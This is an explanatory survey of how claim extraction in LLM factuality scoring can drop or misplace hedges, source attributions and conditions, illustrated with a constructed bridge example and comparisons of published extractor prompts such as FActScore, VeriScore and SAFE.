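# Loss of hedges, attribution and modality when claims are extracted from language model output

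## How claim extraction works, and what hedges, attribution and modality are

Claim extraction, also called claim decomposition, turns a text into a list of short statements that a person or a program can check one at a time. Tools that score the factual accuracy of long answers from language models usually begin with it. One program, the extractor, reads the answer and writes the list. The extractor is typically a language model given a prompt. A second program, the verifier, compares each statement with evidence. The verifier normally receives the list but not the answer, so a word like "probably" or "if" can affect the verdict only if the extractor keeps it.

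A constructed example will serve throughout. No model wrote this answer and the bridge does not exist:

> The bridge was completed in 1931. It was probably designed by Elena Marsh. According to a local newspaper, two workers died during construction. If the 1928 survey is accurate, the span is 310 metres. I could not find who paid for it.

The first sentence states its claim without a hedge, source or condition. Each of the other four qualifies its claim in a different way.

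### From an answer to a score

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the current pipeline. The extractor processes the answer sentence by sentence and produces a set of claims. A retrieval module searches Wikipedia or the web for each claim and returns snippets of text. The verifier takes one claim at a time with its snippets and labels it supported or not supported. A last step combines the labels into a judgment on the whole answer.

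Later systems mostly follow *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which asked three commercial systems for short biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check every piece of information against Wikipedia. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted the lists of claims, and the annotators corrected them. The team then automated the checking because human labour cost about $4 per biography. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses the same three steps (extract, retrieve, verify) both to build training data and to evaluate models, and notes that implementations differ over how small a claim has to be.

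Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, began with three verdicts: supported, contradicted and inconclusive. Their annotators compared 320 claims with Google results and found 55% supported, under 3% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. Song and her co-authors then merged the last two groups into one "unsupported" label. In that sample, far more of the "unsupported" claims were left unsettled by the search than were refuted by the evidence.

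Claim extraction splits an answer into pieces because long answers mix true and false material, often within one sentence. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences combined supported and unsupported pieces. A single verdict per answer hides this mix. In their illustration, two thirds of the claims in one biography are correct and a tenth of those in another, yet an all-or-nothing rule gives both zero. A "partly supported" label is an alternative, but they objected that its definition may be subjective and that annotators may then agree poorly.

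Some systems do not produce a final graded score. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a checker for answers that a model writes from retrieved documents. The checker flags the entire answer if even one claim is unfaithful.

The usual score is factual precision. Let *y* be an answer, *A(y)* the list of claims that the extractor produces from it, and *C* the body of evidence. Then:

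> *f(y)* = (number of claims in *A(y)* that *C* supports) ÷ (number of claims in *A(y)*)

An answer with ten claims, seven of them supported, scores 0.7. A model's FActScore is the average of *f(y)* over all prompts except those it declines to answer. In the human evaluation, ChatGPT's biographies scored 58.3%, InstructGPT's 42.5%, and those of PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. The formula does not measure completeness, so a model can raise its score by writing less. Song and colleagues therefore combine precision with a recall term, which reaches its maximum once an answer contains a set number of supported claims.

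Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: whether the evidence supports a claim is beyond debate, every claim has equal weight, and the evidence does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, repeats them. The first assumption is harder to meet when claims are hedged. Readers can agree on whether a reference work gives 1931 as the year of completion. But if an article names two candidate architects and leans towards Marsh, careful readers could disagree about whether it supports "Elena Marsh probably designed the bridge". Min and colleagues chose biographies partly to avoid such cases, and they warn that their score does not apply to facts that are "more nuanced, open-ended, and debatable".

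A more basic limit is that the formula represents the answer only by *A(y)* and has no term for how firmly the writer made each claim. If the extractor turns a guess into a plain statement, the guess is scored as a plain statement.

Admissions of ignorance are also treated inconsistently. A refusal to answer is left out of the average, but an admission inside an otherwise responsive answer can be extracted as a claim. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims from PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as not supported. One was that Zamfir Arbore's life was poorly documented and that little information about him was available. The last sentence of the bridge answer is a similar admission.

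### Content and commitment

*A Semi-Automatic Framework to Discover Epistemic Modalities in Scientific Articles* (2008) divides expressions such as "she may be in her office" into a proposition part (she is in her office) and a modal part ("may"). The proposition is the content. Commitment is how strongly, and in whose name, a writer presents that content as true. "Elena Marsh designed the bridge" and "Elena Marsh probably designed the bridge" have the same content but differ in commitment.

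Commitment is also separate from truth, since a speaker can be certain and wrong. In *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two when they annotate Hebrew parliamentary debates. They borrow a notation from Saurí and Pustejovsky that records a claim's source, its degree of certainty (certain, probable or possible) and whether it is positive or negative. A further value, "underspecified", covers sources who do not commit themselves.

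In this notation, the first bridge sentence has the speaker as its source and is certain and positive. In "probably designed by Elena Marsh", the speaker is still the source, but the certainty falls to probable. The claim about the deaths is certain and positive for the newspaper and underspecified for the speaker. An extractor that drops "probably" therefore changes the degree of commitment, while one that drops "according to a local newspaper" changes whose commitment it is. Attaching a confidence number to each claim could restore the degree of commitment but not the missing source.

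A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the speaker's commitment, as "probably" does in the bridge answer. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2012) quotes Hyland's definition, "the writer withholding full commitment to statements". Hedges are easy to overlook in urgent speech. *You Should Probably Read This* (Katerenchuk and Levitan, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient "I think you need surgery immediately!" Most patients will hear an instruction, although "I think" marks the diagnosis as uncertain. A phrase can also be a hedge when none of its words is one. The guidelines in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) include the example "mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", where "raises the question of" expresses doubt but neither "raises" nor "question" does so alone.

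Attribution marks a statement as coming from a source, like the local newspaper in the bridge answer. The source may be vague. Farkas and colleagues cite a Wikipedia sentence that begins "Some people claim that this results in a better taste", which doesn't let readers find out who those people are. Reporting verbs often mark attribution, and *CREDENCE* (2026), a study of claim extraction, detects them with a list of 27 items including "said", "denied" and "alleged". A list of verbs would miss the attribution in the bridge answer, which uses "according to".

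A condition makes one statement depend on another. In "If the 1928 survey is accurate, the span is 310 metres", the writer asserts the connection between the two statements but does not assert either one. Finding that the survey was wrong would not refute the sentence.

Scope is the part of a sentence to which a hedge, source or condition applies. Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008), in *The BioScope corpus*, marked it by hand in a collection of more than 20,000 sentences from medical and biological texts. In one radiology note, "Right upper lobe volume loss and probably pneumonia", the word "probably" applies only to the pneumonia, and the volume loss is stated without a hedge. A program that identifies scope can keep the certain part of a sentence and treat the rest with caution.

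Readers cannot always tell which words a hedge covers. "Mild viral or reactive airways disease is detected" could describe a disease that is certainly mild but of uncertain type, or one that is either viral and mild or reactive and not mild. Vincze and colleagues found that context rarely settles which reading is right, and they marked the widest one by convention.

### Modal verbs that are not hedges

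Modality marks a statement as possible, probable, necessary or hypothetical rather than as plain fact. English often expresses it with modal verbs such as "can", "may", "might" and "must", but these verbs also have other uses. The "may" in "It may rain" is a hedge because it expresses uncertainty about a fact. The "can" in "The engine can reach 200 km/h" describes the engine's capacity, which the speaker may be entirely sure of, so it is not a hedge.

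Linguists have names for these uses. Owan, Gini and Kang (2022), in *Quirk or Palmer*, use three categories: epistemic modality concerns knowledge, belief and whether something is true, dynamic modality concerns ability or will, and deontic modality concerns permission and obligation ("you may go now"). *MIST* (2022), a collection of annotated scientific prose, has a "capability" label for sentences such as one about a device that can light up a diode. *The Possible, the Plausible, and the Desirable* (2021) uses the example "She can reach the ceiling", which presents the reaching as feasible whether or not it ever happens. Deleting "can" from the engine sentence would therefore change its content without removing any doubt, because the sentence expressed none.

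The modal verb alone is a poor guide to the kind of modality it expresses. Owan and colleagues collected three judgments on each of 4,540 utterances from everyday conversation. Among utterances with a majority label, "can" was dynamic in 592 of 805 cases and epistemic in 161, while "may" was epistemic in 99 of 161. Annotator agreement on the three-way division was only about 60%. Yet the biomedical guidelines of Farkas and colleagues list "can" as a typical hedge word. A program that matched words from that list without looking at context would count many statements of ability as lost hedges.

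Other words are also hedges only in some contexts. "Appear" is a hedge in "the treatment appears to work" but a plain verb in "the larvae appear two days late". Vincze and colleagues treated "or" as speculative in 98% of its occurrences in clinical notes but in under 9% of those in scientific abstracts.

### Disagreement over what counts as a hedge

Annotators also disagree about what counts as a hedge. Choi and colleagues had two annotators label 200 sentences about genetically modified crops as certain or uncertain. The annotators agreed on 153, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.67. They disagreed about a sentence saying that cassava production in Africa had increased "more than threefold" over 25 years, because one of them thought "more than" made it uncertain. The guidelines for Wikipedia text in Farkas and colleagues partly support that view, since they list "More than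 60%" among numerically vague expressions. Goldin and colleagues likewise count "up to" as a hedge in a sentence about a grant of up to 4,000 shekels.

The case against counting "more than" as a hedge is at least as good as the case for it. A speaker can assert a lower bound such as "more than threefold" with complete confidence. If a hedge is defined as lowered commitment, "more than" isn't one, because it changes only the content of the claim. An extractor that drops it still makes an error, but the error is in the quantity rather than the speaker's commitment.

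Published word lists do not reliably identify hedges. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) sorts qualifying language into four bands: epistemic modals, first-person doubt, contrast ("however"), and frequency and scope ("often", "in some cases"). None of the four contains "probably", so the second sentence of the bridge answer would count as unqualified. The Wikipedia guidelines include "clearly" and "obviously", which writers use to sound more certain.

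Annotators also disagree about scope, meaning how much of the sentence a hedge covers. In full biological articles, Vincze and colleagues' two annotators reached an agreement score of about 78 out of 100 on which words were hedges and about 63 on exactly which text each hedge covered. In clinical notes, which have shorter sentences and more routine phrasing, the scores were 84 and 82. This disagreement makes any count of hedges lost in extraction uncertain, and counts based on different word lists are not comparable.

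### A faithful list and a flattened one

This disagreement doesn't affect the bridge answer, because its qualifications are all clear cases. The table shows two lists of claims that an extractor might produce from the answer.

| Faithful | Flattened |
|---|---|
| The bridge was completed in 1931. | The bridge was completed in 1931. |
| Elena Marsh probably designed the bridge. | Elena Marsh designed the bridge. |
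| According to a local newspaper, two workers died during construction of the bridge. | Two workers died during construction of the bridge. |
| If the 1928 survey is accurate, the span of the bridge is 310 metres. | The span of the bridge is 310 metres. |
| The writer of the answer could not find who paid for the bridge. | It is unknown who paid for the bridge. |

Both lists are fluent, and in both the extractor has replaced "it" with "the bridge", so each claim makes sense without the others. People also expect a self-contained claim to keep its original meaning. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* requires the extractor to keep negation, quantities, time markers and modality, because dropping them may change that meaning.

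Three rows of the flattened list fail that requirement. The fifth row's error is less obvious because the row still mentions a lack of knowledge. It changes "I could not find", which describes one unsuccessful search, to "It is unknown", which describes the state of the historical record. A single document naming the bridge's financier would refute the new sentence but leave the original true.

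## How splitting and rewriting change what a statement commits to

Splitting an answer into claims and rewriting each claim to stand alone can both change what the text commits to. Five of the operations below strengthen a statement, meaning the claim commits to more than the answer did, and two weaken it. The constructed examples about bridges and drugs show how each error arises but not how often extractors make it.

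### Entailment as the test

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires the source text to entail every extracted claim, meaning that if the source is true, each claim must be true as well. "The bridge was completed in 1931 and painted green" entails "The bridge was completed in 1931", so an extractor may write the shorter sentence. The shorter sentence does not entail the longer one, because it could also be true of a red bridge. Entailment in one direction does not imply entailment in the other, as Da, Chen and colleagues (2024) state in *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation*.

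When checking a claim extracted from hedged text, it helps to ask whether a reader who accepts everything in the source must also accept the claim.

### Deleting a hedge, or leaving it with one half

The simplest way to strengthen a statement is to delete its hedge. For example, an extractor might turn "It was probably designed by Elena Marsh" into "Elena Marsh designed the bridge". A reader can accept the original and still doubt the claim, because "probably" leaves open that she didn't design it. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), a system for scoring factuality, uses a similar pair to instruct a model that judges extracted claims. In that pair, the statement that an update "could potentially fix the bug" does not support the claim that the update fixes it.

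A deleted hedge is easy to overlook because English grammar rarely requires one. People delete hedges too. In a 2001 study, Horn found that scientists often omit the original hedges when they paraphrase hedged statements from the literature (cited in Chen, Song and Heo, 2017, *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words*).

Splitting a sentence can keep a hedge in one statement and drop it from another. In "The drug probably lowers blood pressure and reduces strokes", the word "probably" most naturally applies to both verbs. An extractor that cuts the sentence at "and" produces "The drug probably lowers blood pressure" and "The drug reduces strokes", so the claim about strokes loses its hedge.

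The writer may instead mean that trials have established the reduction in strokes and that only the effect on blood pressure is uncertain, in which case the split is correct. This reading is more likely if the sentence repeats the subject, as in "The drug probably lowers blood pressure, and it reduces strokes."

On the wider reading, the obvious repair is to repeat the hedge in both claims. For "probably" this is valid. Suppose the word means a probability above one half. Every case in which A and B both hold is a case in which A holds, so

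> P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

"Probably (A and B)" entails "probably A" and "probably B", because if the probability that both hold is above one half, the probability of each must be too. But the two separate claims together are weaker than the original. If A and B are independent and each has a probability of 0.6, each is probable, but the probability that both hold is 0.36.

The same repair goes wrong with "unlikely", because doubt about a combination need not apply to each part. Take the sentence "It is unlikely that the bridge opened on time and within budget". Suppose the chance that it opened on time was 0.7, the chance that it stayed within budget was 0.4, and the two were independent. The chance of both was 0.28, so the sentence is true. Copying "unlikely" to each half produces "It is unlikely that the bridge opened on time", which is false.

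An exact probability can also become wrong when it is copied to each part of a split statement. "There is a 70% chance that A and B" entails that A has at least a 70% chance, but not exactly 70%, because A might be almost certain and B the doubtful part. An extractor therefore cannot rely on one rule for copying hedges.

### Removing the source

In the bridge answer, "According to a local newspaper, two workers died during construction" can become "Two workers died during construction of the bridge". The original sentence does not entail this claim, since newspapers make mistakes. Similarly, neither "X said that p" nor "X believes that p" entails p.

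Other verbs, such as "discover" and "know", do guarantee the statement that follows them. Linguists call these verbs factive, and call verbs such as "say" and "believe" non-factive. "The inspector discovered that the deck was cracked" can be true only if the deck was cracked, so an extractor may shorten it to "The deck was cracked", but not if the verb is "said". If the deck turns out to be sound, the writer who chose "discovered" was wrong about it, so it is fair to count the extracted claim as the writer's own.

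Negation helps to tell the two groups apart. "The inspector did not discover that the deck was cracked" still implies that the deck was cracked, and so does the question "Did the inspector discover that the deck was cracked?" If "say" replaces "discover", neither sentence indicates whether the deck was cracked. Content that survives in this way is a presupposition, which Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, describe as background information that negation and questions do not cancel. Verbs are only one way to create presuppositions. Their example "Did the Queen cheer because London is the capital of France?" is a question about the Queen that presupposes the false statement about London.

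A fixed list of factive verbs would still produce errors. "If the inspector discovers that the deck is cracked, the city will close the bridge" leaves open whether the deck is cracked, although "discover" is factive in simpler sentences. Writers also use "found" for both settled discoveries and disputed study results. Liu and colleagues avoid deciding which verbs are factive by applying one rule to "said", "found" and "estimates" that keeps the source in every claim. This prevents strengthening, but the extractor never states a claim without its source, even when a factive verb would justify it.

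### Two readings of attribution

A claim that keeps its source can still be ambiguous. "According to a local newspaper, two workers died during construction" can be a statement about what the newspaper reported, which is true if the newspaper printed that report, whether or not anyone died. It can also be a statement about the deaths, with the newspaper as indirect evidence. On that reading, the writer has misinformed the reader if nobody died.

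The user's question often shows which reading the writer intended. An answer to "What did the newspapers report about the construction?" is about the newspapers, while an answer to "How many workers died?" cites them as evidence for the figure. Not every extraction prompt includes the question. The prompt in *MaxIM* (2026), a study of summarisation, includes only the passage to split, but the one in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), a study of how helpful instruction-tuned models are, also includes the question.

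Liu and colleagues choose the reading about the source. Their extraction prompt makes the source the subject of the claim and treats the reporting as the objective fact. This gives the verifier a clear task, but it can miss the point of the sentence. Chen and colleagues note that citing a source is a form of hedging because it shifts the burden to the source's author. That fits the reading about the deaths better, because a writer has a burden to shift only when presenting the statement as something to believe.

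An experiment by Du and colleagues indicates that the choice of source also carries information. They took 3,462 facts, replaced each correct answer with a wrong one, phrased every false statement in 19 ways, and tested whether 18 language models accepted them. Appeals to authority, such as "According to the World Factbook", were among the most persuasive phrasings, and reports of someone's belief, such as "My brother believes", were among the least. Neither phrasing entails the statement, so entailment cannot explain the difference. The models responded as if some sources were better evidence than others.

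The study used sentence templates and models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, so it does not establish how people respond. But it suggests that an extractor that changes "according to the World Factbook" to "according to some sources" discards most of the attribution's value as evidence, a loss that a simple check for attribution would not detect.

### Splitting a condition

An extractor may split a conditional statement into two unconditional claims. For example, it may turn "If the 1928 survey is accurate, the span is 310 metres" into "The 1928 survey is accurate" and "The span of the bridge is 310 metres". The original entails neither claim, only that the second is true if the first is. If the survey was wrong and the span is 290 metres, the original can still be true while both extracted claims are false.

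Splitting at "and" is safe in an unhedged sentence because a writer who asserts "A and B" asserts both halves. Each half of a conditional also looks like a complete statement, so an extractor that divides sentences by their grammar can split at "if" as it would at "and". It may also omit the condition. Liu and colleagues give the example of a refund for customers who cancel within one week, which becomes a refund for customers in general.

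Extracting a claim from a counterfactual condition can reverse the writer's meaning. "If the 1928 survey had been accurate, the span would be 310 metres" suggests that the survey was wrong, so extracting "The 1928 survey is accurate" attributes to the writer a claim that the writer appears to reject.

A condition can be stated without "if". Du and colleagues include suppositions, such as "Suppose London is the capital of France", among their conditional forms. A supposition can be a separate sentence that governs those after it: "Suppose the 1928 survey is accurate. The span is 310 metres." Nothing in the second sentence marks it as hypothetical.

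### Hedges outside the sentence

Ordinary hedges can also be separate from the statements they qualify. Suppose an answer lists "a strike at the steelworks" under the heading "Possible reasons for the delay". An extractor may write "A strike at the steelworks delayed the bridge". This loses the hedge "possible", which was only in the heading but applied to every item in the list.

When a hedge is in a separate sentence from the claim it qualifies, the result of an entailment test depends on how much text the test includes. For example, a text might read, "What follows is my best guess. The bridge opened in May." The claim "The bridge opened in May" passes when tested against the second sentence alone, because it is an exact copy, but fails against both sentences, because the writer offered the date as a guess.

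Liu and colleagues tell their judging model to look for hedges and conditions anywhere in the source text. But in their test of extraction quality, the extractor received only a chunk of about 300 characters and the chunk immediately before it, so its input would not have included a hedge two chunks earlier. The extraction prompt in *FARCA* (2026), a method for training models with factual feedback, supplies a single sentence.

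Even when an extractor receives the whole answer, its instructions may exclude the hedge. The prompt in *One Token Away from Collapse* excludes "framing sentences, transitions, or meta-commentary". Removing the prompt's own examples, such as "In conclusion...", is harmless, but "What follows is my best guess" is also a framing sentence, and removing it makes the guess look like a plain statement.

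Sometimes a text leaves unclear what an expression of doubt applies to. Chen and colleagues discuss a medical abstract that contrasts the established role of one stomach infection with "conflicting results" in patients with HIV infection and AIDS. The sentence does not identify who reported the conflicting results or exactly which statement they concern. An extractor that has to write self-contained claims from this sentence must choose among interpretations that the source leaves open.

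### Doubt and sources that spread too far

An extractor can also make the opposite error and add a qualification to statements that had none. Suppose an answer opens with "Some of this may be wrong" and then makes 20 plain statements, including "The bridge was completed in 1931". An extractor that copies the disclaimer onto each statement would turn that one into "The bridge may have been completed in 1931".

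If a writer is 95% sure of each of 20 independent statements, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The writer therefore has good reason to warn that the text may contain an error while remaining confident in each statement. The disclaimer does not justify changing a statement to say that something "may have been completed", because that wording conveys much less than 95% confidence.

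Other disclaimers apply to every item. An extractor should attach "All of these dates are guesses" to each date it extracts, because omitting it would make the claims stronger than the original. Words such as "some" and "all" show which items a disclaimer covers, so an extractor that always copies the opening disclaimer, or always drops it, will make errors.

An attribution can spread to a neighboring sentence in the same way. Consider "According to a local newspaper, two workers died during construction. The contractor had ignored safety rules." An extractor may write "According to a local newspaper, the contractor had ignored safety rules". But the writer made that accusation, and the newspaper may have printed nothing about safety. The extracted claim weakens the writer's commitment to the accusation and wrongly attributes it to the newspaper.

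This can also happen within one sentence. In "The newspaper reported two deaths, a scandalous number for so small a bridge", the words after the comma are the writer's comment. Rewriting the sentence as "The newspaper reported that the number of deaths was scandalous" attributes that comment to the newspaper.

Sometimes an attribution also covers the next sentence. In "According to a local newspaper, two workers died during construction. Both fell from the east tower", the second sentence probably continues the newspaper's account, so leaving out the source would strengthen the claim. The grammar is the same as in the contractor example, so a reader has to rely on the subject matter to decide where the newspaper's account ends.

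### What a one-way test misses

A test that checks only whether the original text entails the claim can catch an attribution stretched to cover a statement it didn't originally apply to. "The contractor ignored safety rules" does not entail that any newspaper said so. The same test misses a disclaimer copied onto a statement the writer made without one. Whatever is true is possible, so "The bridge was completed in 1931" entails "The bridge was possibly completed in 1931", and the claim passes even though it has lost most of the writer's commitment.

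Readers usually infer from "possibly" that the writer is unsure, which the source does not state. This inference does not affect an entailment test, which covers only what the words guarantee. "Possibly" does not guarantee doubt, because someone can say without contradiction that a date is possible and, in fact, certain.

A statement can be true without being probable on the evidence. For example, a bridge may have been completed in 1931 even though all the surviving evidence points to 1932. But a speaker who says without a hedge that it was completed in 1931 is committed to that date being at least probable. A judge who applies the test to commitments will therefore accept "probably" as well.

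Testing in the reverse direction reveals these weakenings, because "possibly p" does not entail "p". The table gives the result in each direction. It uses the commitment version of the test for "probably" and the simplest logical reading of "if", which makes "if A, then B" false only when A is true and B is false.

| Source text → extracted claim | Source entails claim | Claim entails source |
|---|---|---|
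| "Probably p" → "p" | No | Yes |
| "Probably (A and B)" → "B" | No | No |
| "X said that p" → "p" | No | No |
| "X discovered that p" → "p" | Yes | No |
| "If A then B" → "B" | No | Yes |
| "My best guess follows. p" → "p" | No | No |
| "p" → "possibly p" | Yes | No |
| "p" → "X said that p" | No | No |

Requiring entailment in both directions would reject too many claims. In the row for "discovered", "p" is a legitimate claim to extract, but it does not entail the original sentence. Any claim that leaves out a detail would fail too. Liu and colleagues accept "Alice played for Team B" as a claim from a sentence that also gives the year 2008, because they consider the core statement unchanged. A reverse test would have to compare the degree of commitment and ignore such details.

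### The demand for short, single-fact claims

Common instructions to extractors make some of these errors more likely. *MaxIM* asks for sentences that each express "a single fact or assertion". *CREDENCE* allows at most one independently verifiable assertion per claim and, in its prompt, tells the extractor to split compound sentences and preserve all entities. A hedge is not an entity, so an extractor could follow both instructions and drop every hedge. *CREDENCE* also requires the list of claims to cover the sentence's meaning, but this requirement is less specific.

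The prompt published in *Loki*, an open-source fact-checking tool (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), says each claim should have "less than 15 words". The faithful version of the bridge condition, "If the 1928 survey is accurate, the span of the bridge is 310 metres", has 14. But the prompt also asks for complete names, and with "the Elm Street Bridge" the sentence grows to 16. The limit therefore encourages dropping the condition, which shortens the sentence to 10 words, but doesn't require it, since "If the 1928 survey is accurate, the Elm Street Bridge spans 310 metres" has only 13.

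It is unknown how often the limit has this effect. Li and colleagues gave every system ready-made claims when they compared *Loki* with other fact-checkers, so their results do not show how often this happens. *Loki* displays the original text beside the extracted claims, so a journalist using it could notice a missing condition. An automatic score computed from the claims alone would not reveal the omission.

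Short claims can keep their qualifications. The web page for Microsoft's *Claimify*, another extractor, lists this claim, which a simple prompt produced: "Some experts estimate Argentina's annual inflation rate could reach 300%". It keeps a source and a modal verb in ten words.

The idea of a smallest possible claim creates another difficulty. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) based their extractor on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism and on neo-Davidsonian semantics, which breaks sentences into simple statements about individuals and events. In their scheme, each claim states a property of one individual or a relation between two. They rewrote 21 example decompositions by hand in this style and prompted a model with them.

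The scheme works well for adverbs of manner. "Marsh designed the bridge slowly" becomes four statements: there was an act of designing, Marsh performed it, its object was the bridge, and it was slow. "Probably" does not fit this pattern, because in "Marsh probably designed the bridge" there may have been no act for it to describe. A list that begins with "Marsh performed an act of designing" asserts what the writer left open, and a later item about probability cannot undo that.

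Liu and colleagues show the same pattern with a qualification that is not a hedge. Their example sentence gives France's population as 64.5 million "excluding overseas departments". One extractor that writes only subject-relation-object triples states the population without the exclusion, which it puts in a separate claim. If the verifier checks each claim alone, the exclusion does not affect its verdict on the population.

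Wanner and colleagues also score extractors in a way that favours more claims. Their DecompScore is the average number of extracted claims per passage that a model judges the original sentence to support. On biographies, their own extractor scored 42.3, the *FActScore* prompt about 32, and a prompt from another dataset 20.0. DecompScore does not penalise unsupported claims, so an extractor that produced 40 supported claims and 10 strengthened ones per passage would outrank one that produced 35 supported claims and no errors.

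Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, found a trade-off between the accuracy gained by splitting and the noise it adds. They also classified extraction errors into types that, as listed by Liu and colleagues, include omitted context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and altered meaning. A lost hedge could count as omitted context or altered meaning, so readers could not tell from the totals for these types how many errors concern commitment.

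A single-fact claim can keep its hedges. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) calls a claim indivisible if it cannot be broken into simpler claims "without loss of meaning". By that definition, "Elena Marsh probably designed the bridge" is indivisible. *VeriFact* (2025), which checks clinical text against patient records, defines an atomic claim as a single assertion that may be factual or a hypothesis posed by the text.

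Other instructions work against this protection. The prompt in *FARCA* instructs the extractor to remove "speculation" and keep only factual content. Given "It was probably designed by Elena Marsh", this instruction permits the extractor either to omit the whole sentence as speculative or to remove only "probably". Omitting the sentence makes the list less complete, while removing the word produces a flat assertion that the writer never made.

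### The demand that claims stand alone

Prompts also ask for claims that readers can understand without context, and *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* requires such claims to keep their original meaning as well. A claim can be easy to understand and still have lost part of its meaning. For example, a rewriting step will replace the pronouns in "She probably designed it". If the result is "Elena Marsh designed the bridge", the hedge is missing, and checking the claim by itself cannot reveal that.

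*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) sets two criteria for rewriting a claim. The rewritten claim must have the same truth conditions on its own as the original had in context. Among the versions that meet this criterion, the best is the one that the most documents fully support. For example, calling Ann Jansson a Swedish footballer identifies her, and if the claim also gave her date of birth, documents that do not mention the date could not fully support it.

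The requirement of equal truth conditions protects both hedges and sources. An extractor that followed only the preference for widely supported claims would tend to drop sources but favour hedged claims. Fewer documents support a claim that names the local newspaper as its source, because a history of the bridge that records two deaths may not mention the newspaper. "Marsh probably designed the bridge" may have more support than the same claim without "probably", because documents that only suggest that she designed it may support the hedged claim, as well as those that establish it.

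Gunjal and Durrett tested a method that mainly clarifies names. A model first decides whether the main subject of a claim is ambiguous, then adds an identifying detail such as a profession. Gunjal and Durrett assume the ambiguity usually concerns a single person or thing. The model does not search the rest of the answer for hedges or conditions in either step.

Their experiments do show that added words can change a verdict. They rewrote 812 claims from ChatGPT answers using two simpler prompts, then generated evidence that supported the main claim but omitted a detail that the rewriting had added. The verdict changed from supported to unsupported for 3.9% of the claims with the more restrictive prompt and 13.4% with the less restrictive one. The researchers checked these cases by hand and judged that 43.8% of those from the more restrictive prompt and 72.5% of those from the less restrictive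 one contained unnecessary detail.

Gunjal and Durrett did not test misplaced sources or disclaimers, but the mechanism could apply to them. A rewriting step that replaces "it" with "the bridge" may also bring in "according to a local newspaper" from the previous sentence. That addition would probably be right in the claim about workers falling from the east tower. If it were added to the claim that the contractor ignored safety rules, documents confirming the violation would not fully support the claim unless they also mentioned the newspaper's report.

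## What published extractors do with hedged, attributed and conditional sentences

An extractor's instructions partly determine whether it makes these errors. Published prompts handle qualified statements in one of three ways. Some have no rule for them, so the outcome depends on the model and the examples in the prompt. Some require the extractor to keep the qualifying words in the claim. Others require it to discard the statement as unverifiable, which prevents it from becoming a stronger claim but leaves part of the answer unchecked.

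VeriScore, Distill and Align, and Claimify generally keep statements attributed to a source and discard speculation in the writer's own voice. Their instructions are less clear about conditions and contain no rule for the word "probably".

### Prompts without a rule

FActScore, a 2023 scorer for biographies, splits each sentence into claims without showing the extractor the surrounding sentences. Song and colleagues object that it extracts everything in a text, whether or not it can be verified. This causes little trouble in biographies, which mostly introduce people and events, but answers to open questions also contain advice, examples and hypotheticals.

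SAFE, a scorer that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, reuses the FActScore prompt with a short task description in front, then adds two steps. A model rewrites vague references in each claim, using the whole answer as context, and a further call decides whether the claim is relevant to the question. Neither step is designed to preserve hedges, attribution or conditions. "Elena Marsh designed the bridge" would pass both even if the answer had hedged it, because the claim has no vague references and is relevant to a question about the bridge.

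The relevance step removes claims because they are classified as irrelevant, not because they are speculative. Song and colleagues ran SAFE on five texts, and it removed 11% of 211 claims. Of the removed claims, 58% were actually relevant. One gave the construction dates of a castle in Sicily, in an answer to a question about how castles looked.

DnD, by Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), splits and rewrites a sentence using a single prompt that includes the surrounding paragraph. According to *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, neither DnD nor SAFE has instructions for sentences that contain no factual claim. Both therefore process "I could not find who paid for it" the same way as "The bridge was completed in 1931".

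A capable model may copy "probably" into a claim even though these prompts have no rule for hedges. But the prompts can also encourage very fine splitting, which creates more claims that need their own copy of the hedge. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* shows that the FActScore prompt split one sentence about Harrison Ford's birth into claims that included "1942 is a year" and "July is a month". In that paper's comparison, the FActScore prompt averaged about 23 claims per input, and VeriScore's averaged about 8.

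### VeriScore: discard hypotheticals, keep quotations

Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to extract only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state with the modifiers needed to identify it. The extractor receives one marked sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after it, plus the question if there is one. When the marked sentence has nothing to verify, the extractor outputs "No verifiable claim."

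The prompt excludes stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, suggestions, advice and instructions. Its two examples of hypotheticals are "would be" and the subjunctive. It instructs the extractor to copy quotations word for word, with the source when the text gives one.

One worked example applies both rules to a sentence about Kevin Garnett, a basketball player who stayed for years with an unsuccessful team. The sentence quotes him as saying "you can't get your youth back" and adds that NBA history might have been different if he had played elsewhere. The answer given in the example contains only the claim that Garnett said those words. It omits the whole counterfactual, including the "might".

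These rules leave several common cases open. "According to a local newspaper, two workers died" reports the newspaper's content without quoting it, so the quotation rule does not clearly apply. "If the 1928 survey is accurate, the span is 310 metres" is conditional but contains neither "would be" nor a subjunctive. "Probably" is not on the list of exclusions, and the definition's examples of necessary modifiers cover place, time and relative clauses. A model could reasonably treat a hedge as necessary too, but the prompt does not require it.

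The faithful version of the bridge condition fits the prompt's length rule, which allows one sentence with at most one embedded clause.

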